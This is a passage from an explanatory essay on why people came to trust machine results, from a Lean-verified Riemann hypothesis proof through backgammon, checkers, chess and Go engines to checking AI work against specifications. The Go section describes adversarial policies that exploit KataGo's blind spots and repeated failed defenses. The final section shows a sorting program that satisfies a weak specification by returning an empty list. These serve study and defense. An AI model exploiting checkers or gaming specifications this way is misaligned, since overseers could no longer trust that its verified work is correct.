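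People also agreed on what to test. Anthropic had called Comparator the standard validation tool in August, when it announced an earlier result about the zeta function. Buzzard's questions appeared on Xena eight days before Alpöge's release. The referees of the Kepler proof and the first readers of the four-color proof had no such list and had to work out for themselves what checks would be enough.

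### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the proof massively, and it took five days. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. The shorter version is less than half a percent of the length of the original and not much longer than Gonthier's proof of the four-color theorem.

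Rubinstein reported the next day that the proof had passed every check. Comparator confirmed that the five theorems matched the statement file, and six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run. Rubinstein's computers did not allow the sandbox that Comparator normally uses, but Sutherland used the sandbox and got the same result.

Sernau's team rewrote the original proof rather than finding a new one, so their version is not an independent proof of the theorem. It does make the result easier to trust, because a proof of this size has far fewer places to hide an exploit, more people can recheck it, and someone could conceivably read it.

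### What nobody has explained yet

The developers ended their certification by saying they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas. Rubinstein had already started on this with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, producing a 164-page guide on November 21 and expanding it to 265 pages the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that it proves. It only reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore see why the inequality would be enough, but has to rely on Lean for the proof that it holds.

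In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros at least a fixed distance from the line with real part 1. Human experts had already unpacked that proof when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared on October 19. But the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis draws on much more mathematics, and Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the full proof in Cambridge, the audience barely fit in the lecture theater, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

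According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognized the proof as of November 25. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but its rules require that the solution be published, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept the result by the end of that time. A Lean archive on a personal website probably does not count as publication, so someone may first have to write a paper.

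## Why did backgammon, checkers and chess players start to believe machine moves?

Backgammon players can test a move without knowing the reason for it. They play the game out many times from the position it leads to, count the points, and do the same for the move they would have preferred. This works because a good move only has to lead to better results than the alternatives. Mathematicians can rarely settle a question by testing many cases. Checking more than ten trillion zeros of the zeta function did not settle the Riemann hypothesis, because a single exception further on would have refuted it.

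### Learning backgammon from self-play

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker "hits" it and sends it back to the far end. The winner normally scores one point, or two if the loser has not taken any checkers off the board (a gammon).

Programmers had usually built backgammon programs by copying human experts. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a program that learned by playing against itself. It used a neural network to estimate the result that each position would lead to, and it chose the move with the best estimate. After each move, the training method adjusted the network to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one. If the network estimated an average gain of 0.2 points for White, and then 0.4 one move later, training raised the first estimate a little.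 It also raised the estimates from earlier in the game, by less for each step back. At the end of the game, the actual score took the place of the next estimate.

The network started with random settings, so its first games were terrible and could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit the opponent's checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the checkers' positions as input matched Neurogammon, which Tesauro had trained on expert games. The versions that faced champions also used some features Tesauro had designed for Neurogammon, so they relied partly on human knowledge.

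In 1991 the backgammon program TD-Gammon lost to three top players by 13 points over 51 games. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's highest-rated players, analyzed dozens of the program's games and concluded that its positional judgment was far better than his.

### How a rollout works

Woolsey's analysis relied on rollouts. In a rollout, a program plays both sides of a position to the end thousands of times with different dice, and the average score is an estimate of what the position is worth. The dice make any single game a poor guide, but luck matters less as the number of games grows. If σ is the standard deviation of a single result (roughly, how far it tends to fall from the average), the standard error of the average over N games is

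standard error = σ/√N

If the standard deviation is 1 point per game, the standard error is 0.028 points after 1,296 games and 0.010 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many games. Robertie's 40 games had a standard error of about 0.16 points per game and a margin of 0.025, so they were too few to tell who was stronger. In practice the standard deviation is greater than 1 point, because gammons count double and players can raise the stakes.

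When players compare two moves, both averages contain errors, so after 1,296 games of each, the difference has a standard error of 0.028 × √2, or about 0.04. Woolsey, writing in GammOnLine (2000), recalled rolling out every opening play 1,296 times with an early program, Expert Backgammon. For a roll of 4-2, the rollout put an inferior play slightly ahead of the standard one. A rollout of over 5,000 games showed that this was a fluke. He was testing many plays at once, which made it more likely that at least one result would be wrong by chance.

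### The openings that experts changed

For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting." They used the 1 to move a checker from their six point to their five point, where it stood alone. If the opponent did not hit it, they could add a second checker on the next turn to make a strong blocking point. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout in which slotting did worse than "splitting," which uses the 1 to separate the two checkers furthest from home. A few top players tried splitting and won tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

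Those tournament wins probably persuaded more people than they should have. Later rollouts put the difference between the two plays at less than 0.01 points per game. Even with a standard deviation of 1 point per game, detecting a difference that small with reasonable confidence would take about 100,000 games of each play. No group of tournament players could supply that many, so the rollouts were the only good evidence.

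The experts had also gone slightly too far. For *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, GNU Backgammon, a free program, played out the main candidates 46,656 times each, using the strongest version available in early 2006. The work took more than seven months. These were the average scores for the player making the move:

| Opening roll | Slotting | Splitting | Better play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slotting, by 0.0043 |
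| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Splitting, by 0.0087 |
| 5-1 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Splitting, by 0.0087 |

Backgammon experts had given up slotting with a 2-1 on the evidence of one program, but the play came out narrowly ahead when a stronger program repeated the test. Simply counting the results would have left a standard error of at least 0.0046 on each score, too large to show which play was better. The stronger program reduced the error to less than 0.001 by estimating how lucky each side's dice had been and subtracting that from the result.

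### Errors that more games cannot remove

Zare (2002), in *Rollouts*, sums up what a rollout measures in an equation:

final result = value of the position + net luck + net skill

Net skill is the effect of one side playing better than the other. More games bring the average luck closer to zero, but they don't remove the error that results when a program keeps misplaying one side of a position.

Zare describes a position in which only Black has real decisions to make. The program Jellyfish played it out 9,000 times and valued it at 0.464 points for Black, with a margin of error of 0.004. A rival program, Snowie, gave about 0.54 when it looked furthest ahead. That gap is too large to be explained by luck. Since only Black could make mistakes with the checkers, bad play could only lower Black's score, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Jellyfish's margin of error measured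 only how precisely the 9,000 games had estimated the result of its own play.

Players usually want to know which of two moves is better, not exactly what a position is worth. TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, yet it chose moves like a master. Tesauro explains that the candidate moves lead to similar positions, so the network makes nearly the same error on each, and the errors cancel when the moves are compared. Correlated errors therefore let a flawed program rank moves correctly, though they also make agreement between two programs less convincing.

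This fails when two moves lead to different kinds of game. Slotting leads more often to a back game, in which a player who is far behind keeps checkers in the opponent's home board and waits for a chance to hit. Woolsey pointed out in 2000 that programs played the later stages of back games badly. That might be enough to make splitting look better than slotting with a 2-1, and the rollouts of 2006 fit that suspicion. Woolsey also wondered whether programs preferred races and quick attacks only because they were good at them.

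Experts had good reason to trust rollouts for ordinary positions. They could repeat a rollout with another program and examine the moves played in it. Programs also held their own against people. In 1997, two leading players each played 300 games against the program Jellyfish for high stakes. One finished 58 points ahead and the other 58 points behind, so the program broke even over the 600 games.

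### A proof that checkers is a draw

Checkers has no dice, so a computer can in principle work out the exact result of perfect play. Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta, narrowly lost a world championship match in 1992 to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. By 1996 it was much stronger than any living player. But a winning record doesn't prove that a program never makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reported a computer proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, along with a strategy that never loses.

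Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one at a time. Schaeffer's team first computed the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, starting with the fewest pieces and working up. Then they searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions.

The forward search could skip most of the game's positions. To prove that Black can always get at least a draw, the team needed only one good move for Black in each position, but had to consider every possible reply by White. They then proved the same for White. The search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million.

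### Wrong data that passed every test

The result depends on the databases of small positions, because an error there can spread into everything built on it. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes how the Chinook team learned of such an error. In 2001 two outsiders, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice, independently computed the results for positions with up to eight pieces. Their results differed from Chinook's for some seven-piece positions, and Chinook's database turned out to be wrong about a few thousand of them. The team had completed that work years earlier, and the faulty data had passed all their tests.

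Those tests checked for consistency. For example, a won position must have at least one move that leads to a position lost for the opponent. Wrong values can still pass. Suppose each player can only move a king back and forth. Someone could mark the position with Black to move as a win for Black because Black's move leads to a position marked as lost for White. They could mark White's position as lost because White's only move leads back to the one marked as won for Black. The two labels are consistent with each other, but the game never ends, so the correct result is a draw.

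Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the best check is for someone else to compute the databases and compare the results. They twice offered to exchange results with another group working on the larger databases, but the group declined. By 2007 they could report that some of the computations had been independently verified.

They also had to guard against faulty equipment. They had a bad processor, a bad memory chip and a disk crash. They stored a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, with every block of 1,024 bytes, and recalculated it whenever they read the block. This exposed damaged data and a subtle bug in their program. At least once a month, a file changed while they were copying it over the network. Verifying the finished databases took about 40% of the running time.

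Repeated positions caused a problem for the forward search. A repeated position counts as a draw, so a position's value can depend on the moves that led to it. If a program stores "draw" for a position and reuses it after a different sequence of moves, the result may be wrong. In *Solving Checkers*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues say they avoided this error by not saving any value in the proof that depended unsafely on a repetition.

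The team argued that an undetected error would almost certainly not change the final result, because one wrong position 40 moves into the game is unlikely to affect the value of the first move. Like Lam's argument about the search for a projective plane, this argument covers random errors but not mistakes in the program.

Outsiders cannot download the complete proof, either. Storing it would have taken many tens of terabytes, so the team saved only the top part, about ten million positions. When someone follows a line of play beyond those positions, the program has to recompute the rest, which took about two minutes each time in 2007.

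The proof that checkers is a draw caused little of the unease that the four-color theorem had, although the team had expected some skeptics. Grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw, and a proof that nobody can read is easier to accept when it confirms what experts already think. When the team compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis, they found no errors in the computer's results and only unimportant ones in the human analysis. The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007), a column for players, called the proof "a monumental achievement in computer science."

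### Chess endings that proved the experts wrong

In chess, exhaustive computation often contradicted the experts. An endgame tablebase is a complete table of the correct result and best moves for every position with few pieces left. A program builds it backward from checkmate:

1. It lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
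3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions left over are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program builds the smaller tables first. It also works out how many moves each win takes by counting the rounds.

Players could find out how good a tablebase was by playing against it. Textbooks called queen against rook a routine win. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with the queen against a computer using a tablebase built by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs. The win takes at most 31 moves with perfect play, but Browne failed to win in 50. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the fiftieth move. The computer had defended in ways that looked unnatural to him.

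Thompson's tables also overturned the 19th-century belief that a knight could usually draw against two bishops if the defender reached a setup that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 Thompson showed that the bishops can break this setup and generally win, though it can take 66 moves.

Some of the wins that computers found in chess endings were too long for the rules. A player can claim a draw if each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the 1980s FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed more moves for certain endings that computers had shown to be winnable. But larger tablebases kept revealing longer wins, including one in 1991 that takes 223 moves, with a rook and bishop against two knights. In 1992 FIDE abolished the exceptions and restored the 50-move limit for every ending.

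FIDE could make this change without doubting the tablebases. The rule exists to stop players from continuing forever, and few people wanted to watch 200 moves that neither player understood. But after the change, a tablebase that ignored the rule could list a position as won when it was a draw in a tournament. Its answer was correct for a slightly different game, much as a valid formal proof may prove a slightly different theorem. Some newer tablebases account for the rule.

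### Kasparov and the Deep Blue logs

Tablebases only cover positions with a few pieces, so for most of a game players depend on an engine's judgment. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In the second game it passed up a chance to win pawns, which engines of the time usually took, and made quiet moves that shut down Kasparov's play. Kasparov could not believe a computer had found these moves by itself. He hinted that a person had intervened, comparing the game to Diego Maradona's "hand of God" goal in soccer. Analysts soon decided that Kasparov could probably have drawn the position in which he resigned, so the machine seemed to have played brilliantly and then missed something simple.

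Kasparov asked for the logs, which recorded the moves Deep Blue had considered and the scores it had given them. IBM did not hand them over as he wanted during the match, but later published them on its website. The logs could show whether the moves fitted the program's calculations, but they came from the company he suspected. A better test would have been to give the same machine the same positions again while outsiders watched. Nobody could run that test, because IBM turned down a rematch and retired Deep Blue.

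The score did not prove much either. Deep Blue finished only half a point above an even score, and when equal players play six games and draw about half of them, luck typically shifts each side's score by almost a point. Later engines settled whether a computer could play this well. Within a decade, programs on ordinary computers were beating world champions, and players could run them at home and see them find quiet moves of this kind. In 2017 Kasparov wrote that he no longer believed IBM had cheated.

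### AlphaZero and the objections to its first match

Deep Blue and its successors used scoring rules that people had designed. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, as TD-Gammon had. DeepMind had first developed the method for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that the same design worked for Go, chess and shogi, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

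*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, using its neural network to pick out the most promising moves.

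Many chess programmers objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Both engines had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had worked hard on how it chose when to spend more time on a move. Stockfish ran 64 threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analyzed, which was very little for that many threads. It was also a year-old version without a book of prepared openings, and AlphaZero ran on special chips that outsiders could not buy. DeepMind had arranged the match itself and initially published only ten of the games.

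DeepMind answered many of these objections in 2018 with a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each engine had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version that used an opening book.

AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second, counting a draw as half a point. This suggests that the original conditions had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, as critics said, but didn't explain the whole result. But DeepMind had run both matches, and nobody else had a copy of AlphaZero.

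In 2018, volunteers started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on DeepMind's published description of AlphaZero. Thousands of people lent their computers to play the training games. In 2019, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which DeepMind did not organize. This was much stronger evidence for the method than another match run by DeepMind would have been. Stockfish's developers were convinced enough to add a neural network to their engine in 2020.

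Leela's success does not confirm every judgment AlphaZero made, because two programs that learn in the same way may misjudge the same positions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Players could believe a move was good without learning anything they could use elsewhere. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people and teach them to four top grandmasters.

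When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces long lists of numbers at each layer. Schut's team looked for directions in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it considered and rejected. They called these directions concepts and preferred ones that used as few of the numbers as possible, hoping each would stand for a single idea.

The researchers then filtered the concepts twice. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. It also had to be teachable. They tested this by checking whether examples of the concept helped another AI system that did not already know it choose better moves.

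Finally, the team turned the concepts into puzzles. The grandmasters tried some without help, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one position, most players would keep attacking on the kingside by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples than before.

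Schut and colleagues think that people decide too early which ideas matter in a position, while AlphaZero applies them more flexibly. The experiment is encouraging, but it included only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may have learned to predict AlphaZero without becoming stronger players. The experiment did not test whether they won more games afterward.

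### Where chess engines still go wrong

Engines are now central to how professionals prepare and train, and players generally believe an engine when it identifies a mistake. They still have good reason to question an engine's score in some positions. Schut and colleagues mention research suggesting that small, deliberate changes to a position can mislead AlphaZero.

A more familiar weakness of engines is the fortress, a position in which one side has far fewer pieces but the other cannot break through. In 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose publicized a position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. White's pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Engines of the time gave Black an overwhelming advantage. A moderately good player can see that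 Black's pieces have no useful moves, and can confirm it by playing against the engine until the fifty-move rule ends the game.

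## What did Go players learn from engines, and where did those engines fail them?

Go engines stayed at amateur level for almost twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Then, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Over the next few years, professionals gave up opening moves they had learned as children, because engines rated those moves badly. Later, researchers found a trick that lets a strong amateur beat the same engines almost every time.

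### How Go works

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

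Surrounding territory near the edge takes fewer stones because the edge forms part of the boundary. Stones further in secure less territory but help in later fights, an advantage that players call influence. Much of Go strategy consists of trading territory for influence, and nobody can calculate far enough ahead to know exactly how much the influence will help.

### Move 37

In the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on move 37, placing a stone diagonally above an opposing stone to press it toward the edge. David Silver of DeepMind says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Go players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which normally gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

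When AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol, some people thought there had been a mistake. The forum post *what was so great about move 37* describes how the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional player, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, as if someone had entered the move wrongly. Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators agreed no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

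DeepMind's engineers found that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. This was a prediction about people, which AlphaGo had learned to make from expert games, and it did not measure how good the move was. AlphaGo's search used the prediction to decide which moves to examine first. At each step it examined the move with the highest total of

average result so far + c × p × √N/(1 + n)

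Here p is the predicted chance that a human would play the move, n is how many times the search has tried it, N is how many times the search has tried all the moves in that position in total, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is a million. An untried move with p = 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.1, while a popular move with p = 0.3 that the search has already tried 400,000 times gets less than 0.001. So the search eventually tries the unpopular move, and keeps returning to it if the results are good. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low p.

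Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but the move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said. One of its engineers called it "really a very, very simple program," and Dean, who teaches a course on the subject at Cornell, largely agrees. Both descriptions can be true, because a simple search can find moves that people have learned not to consider.

### How the wins added up

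AlphaGo's win did not prove that move 37 was good. It won three other games in the match without that move and might have won this one with an ordinary move. Around New Year 2017, a stronger version called Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, and in May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in 2015, told Google Arts & Culture that the defeat had made him worry about the future of Go, but that he later felt thankful to have been part of a new era.

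A program that lost 5% of its games would win 60 in a row only about one time in 20, so Master's true loss rate against those professionals was probably below 5%. But the calculation only applies to opponents who play the way they did.

Lee's one win against AlphaGo had already suggested that the program could make serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game fell outside what AlphaGo had calculated, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. The program then made a series of elementary mistakes and resigned.

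### The early 3-3 invasion

Players often start by placing a stone on a 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point. The invader usually gets a small, safe group in the corner, and the other player gets a wall of stones facing the center.

Teachers used to warn students against invading early. A wall is most useful when the rest of the board is empty, so an early invader seemed to give the opponent a lot of influence in exchange for a little territory. Teachers usually advised waiting until other stones had made the wall less valuable.

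Master invaded at 3-3 in the opening against some of the world's best players and won. Invaders had normally followed up with an exchange on the second line, which secured the corner but also repaired weak points in the opponent's wall. Master often skipped this exchange and played elsewhere, which left the wall less solid and gained the invader time. Professionals began to copy the invasion in 2017, and within a year or two it was a routine opening move.

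AlphaGo Zero, the next version of AlphaGo, learned without any human games and gave players another reason to reconsider their corner openings. Silver says that over 40 days of training it found all the standard human corner sequences, then dropped some of them for sequences people did not know. This makes the new choices more convincing, because it had not simply overlooked the human ones. Silver says some of the new sequences are now standard in top competitions.

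### Engines that anyone could question

DeepMind published papers, game records and a collection of analyzed openings, but it never released AlphaGo. A player who thought a wall was worth more than AlphaGo's moves implied could study the published games but could not try a different reply and see what AlphaGo would do.

Other developers soon used DeepMind's published methods to build engines that anyone could download. Facebook released ELF OpenGo, volunteers trained Leela Zero, and David Wu created KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, and that KataGo then beat both ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

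A doubter can now set up a 3-3 invasion, take the side with the wall and play against KataGo from there. KataGo estimates both the chance of winning and the expected margin in points, so the player can see roughly how many points each move loses. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) applies the same kind of test to move 37, using KataGo to estimate Black's lead after that move and after the three alternatives KataGo ranks highest.

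Players could therefore check an opening without trusting DeepMind, much as chess players could use Leela Chess Zero to test AlphaZero's methods. But here too, the engines could make the same mistakes.

### Did professionals get better?

Professional Go players mostly play each other, so their wins and losses cannot show whether they have improved as a group. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used an engine to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning with its estimate if the player had made the engine's choice instead. If the engine estimates a 55% chance after its own move and 52% after the player's, the player has lost three percentage points. The comparison used 58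 billion simulated continuations, or about 10,000 for each move.

The quality of professionals' moves improved significantly after superhuman engines appeared. Shin and colleagues also found that novel moves, meaning ones that nobody in their records had played before in the same situation, became more common and became associated with better play. They suggest that engines may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, which may in turn have improved their decisions.

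The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. Top professionals all gained access to engines at about the same time, so there is no comparable group that went without them. The measurement is also a problem, because the players had been studying with engines similar to the one used to grade them. If those engines share an error, a player who copies it will play worse but score higher. Shared errors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the engines are far stronger than people in ordinary positions, but they could exaggerate it.

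Some changes in professional play began before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on each other. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at random and recorded which predictions changed together. They call this measure tension, and it is high when many areas are unsettled at once and one move can affect several of them.

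Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007 and started to rise after 2008, when programs such as Crazy Stone were improving but still far below the best players. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before the rise. General improvement is unlikely to be the reason, because stronger players have less tension in their games than weaker ones. Cerioli and colleagues think professionals learned from engines to leave more areas unresolved. But the rise began while programs were still much weaker than professionals, so it may have other causes too, and each four-year period contains only about 150 games.

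They also cite research that found players have converged on fewer patterns since engines arrived. This and the finding about novelty can both be true, because when thousands of players adopt the same new opening, their games differ more from past games and less from one another.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they called an adversary, to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could give that network any position, but the adversary had no access to the network's internal settings.

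The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked well only when KataGo did little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained a second adversary, which found a weakness in how KataGo judges whether a group is safe.

The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, often around a small group of the adversary's own. It then surrounds the ring and gradually takes away its liberties. People can easily learn to see the danger and defend against it, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is too late to save the stones.

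The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 steps of search per move, which is well above human strength. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million steps per move, a search that would take a good home computer over an hour.

The same adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This contradicts the assumption behind ordinary ratings that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones.

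Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and strong amateur player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Years of wins had revealed little about it because normal opponents do not try to create these rings. Comparing engines would not have been a reliable safeguard either, since people have used the same method to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Different engines make some of the same mistakes, as the student programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

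KataGo is still an excellent guide for most players, because the dangerous rings seldom arise unless someone aims for them. A player who sees one should count the liberties instead of relying on KataGo's estimate.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning when KataGo used even a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

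Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further defenses. One was a contest of nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the other, they built an engine around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was causing the mistake. These were the results against adversaries trained to attack each defended engine:

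| Defended engine | Search steps per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New engine with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

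All five attacks used some kind of ring. People find the variations similar and about equally easy to handle, but an engine that had learned to handle one could still lose to the next. Another adversary used no ring. It got KataGo's December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, which brought one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move.

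The defenses did make attacks harder. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. They also found that defending against any one known attack took fairly little effort. However, an attacker can keep training after the defender has stopped.

The usual network design is unlikely to be the cause, since the transformer engine failed too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An engine that learns only from games against a copy of itself may never face an opponent that punishes a particular mistake, so it may not learn to correct that mistake. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or letting an engine keep learning while people attack it. They last revised their paper in January 2025, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published a defense that withstands newly trained adversaries.

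### Two extra stones for the world's best player

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He studies with engines for more than ten hours a day, and 37.5% of his moves match their recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5%. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

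Shin Jin-seo lost the first game after an early move by KataGo upset his preparation. He then avoided complicated fights, tried to protect his lead, and won the next two games by 4½ and 11½ points. According to Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success. Pelrine had defeated KataGo years earlier without a head start, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to do so. Shin's result is a better measure of the gap in normal play, while Pelrine's better shows how KataGo performs against someone who knows its weakness.

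The match also showed how much professionals have come to trust engines. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that when an engine leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent is almost certain that the engine has a reply ready. That assumption is usually sensible, but when the group is a large ring, KataGo may have failed to detect that the group is about to be captured.

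## Can machine checking be used to oversee AI work outside mathematics?

Before a checker can confirm that an AI system did a task correctly, someone has to write down exactly what "correctly" means. In mathematics, the statement of the theorem does this. Programmers use a specification, a precise description of what a program must do for every input it may receive. A proof assistant can then check a proof that the program meets its specification.

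### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification:

in the output, no number is larger than the one after it

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the program meets it. The gap is easy to overlook. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) illustrates automatic testing with a sorting test that checks only the order of the output, so the same program would pass that test too.

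The specification must also require each number to appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input. If it required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With the stricter condition added, every list has only one acceptable output.

To prove that a program meets the full specification, people usually look for a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a step. For example, suppose a program takes the input items one at a time and inserts each into its proper place in the output. The statement is that after k steps, the output is in order and contains exactly the first k items. This is true at the start, when k is 0 and the output is empty, and each insertion keeps it true. When k reaches the length of the list, the output therefore contains all the items in order, as the specification requires. Unlike a test, which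 checks one list, this short argument covers lists of every length.

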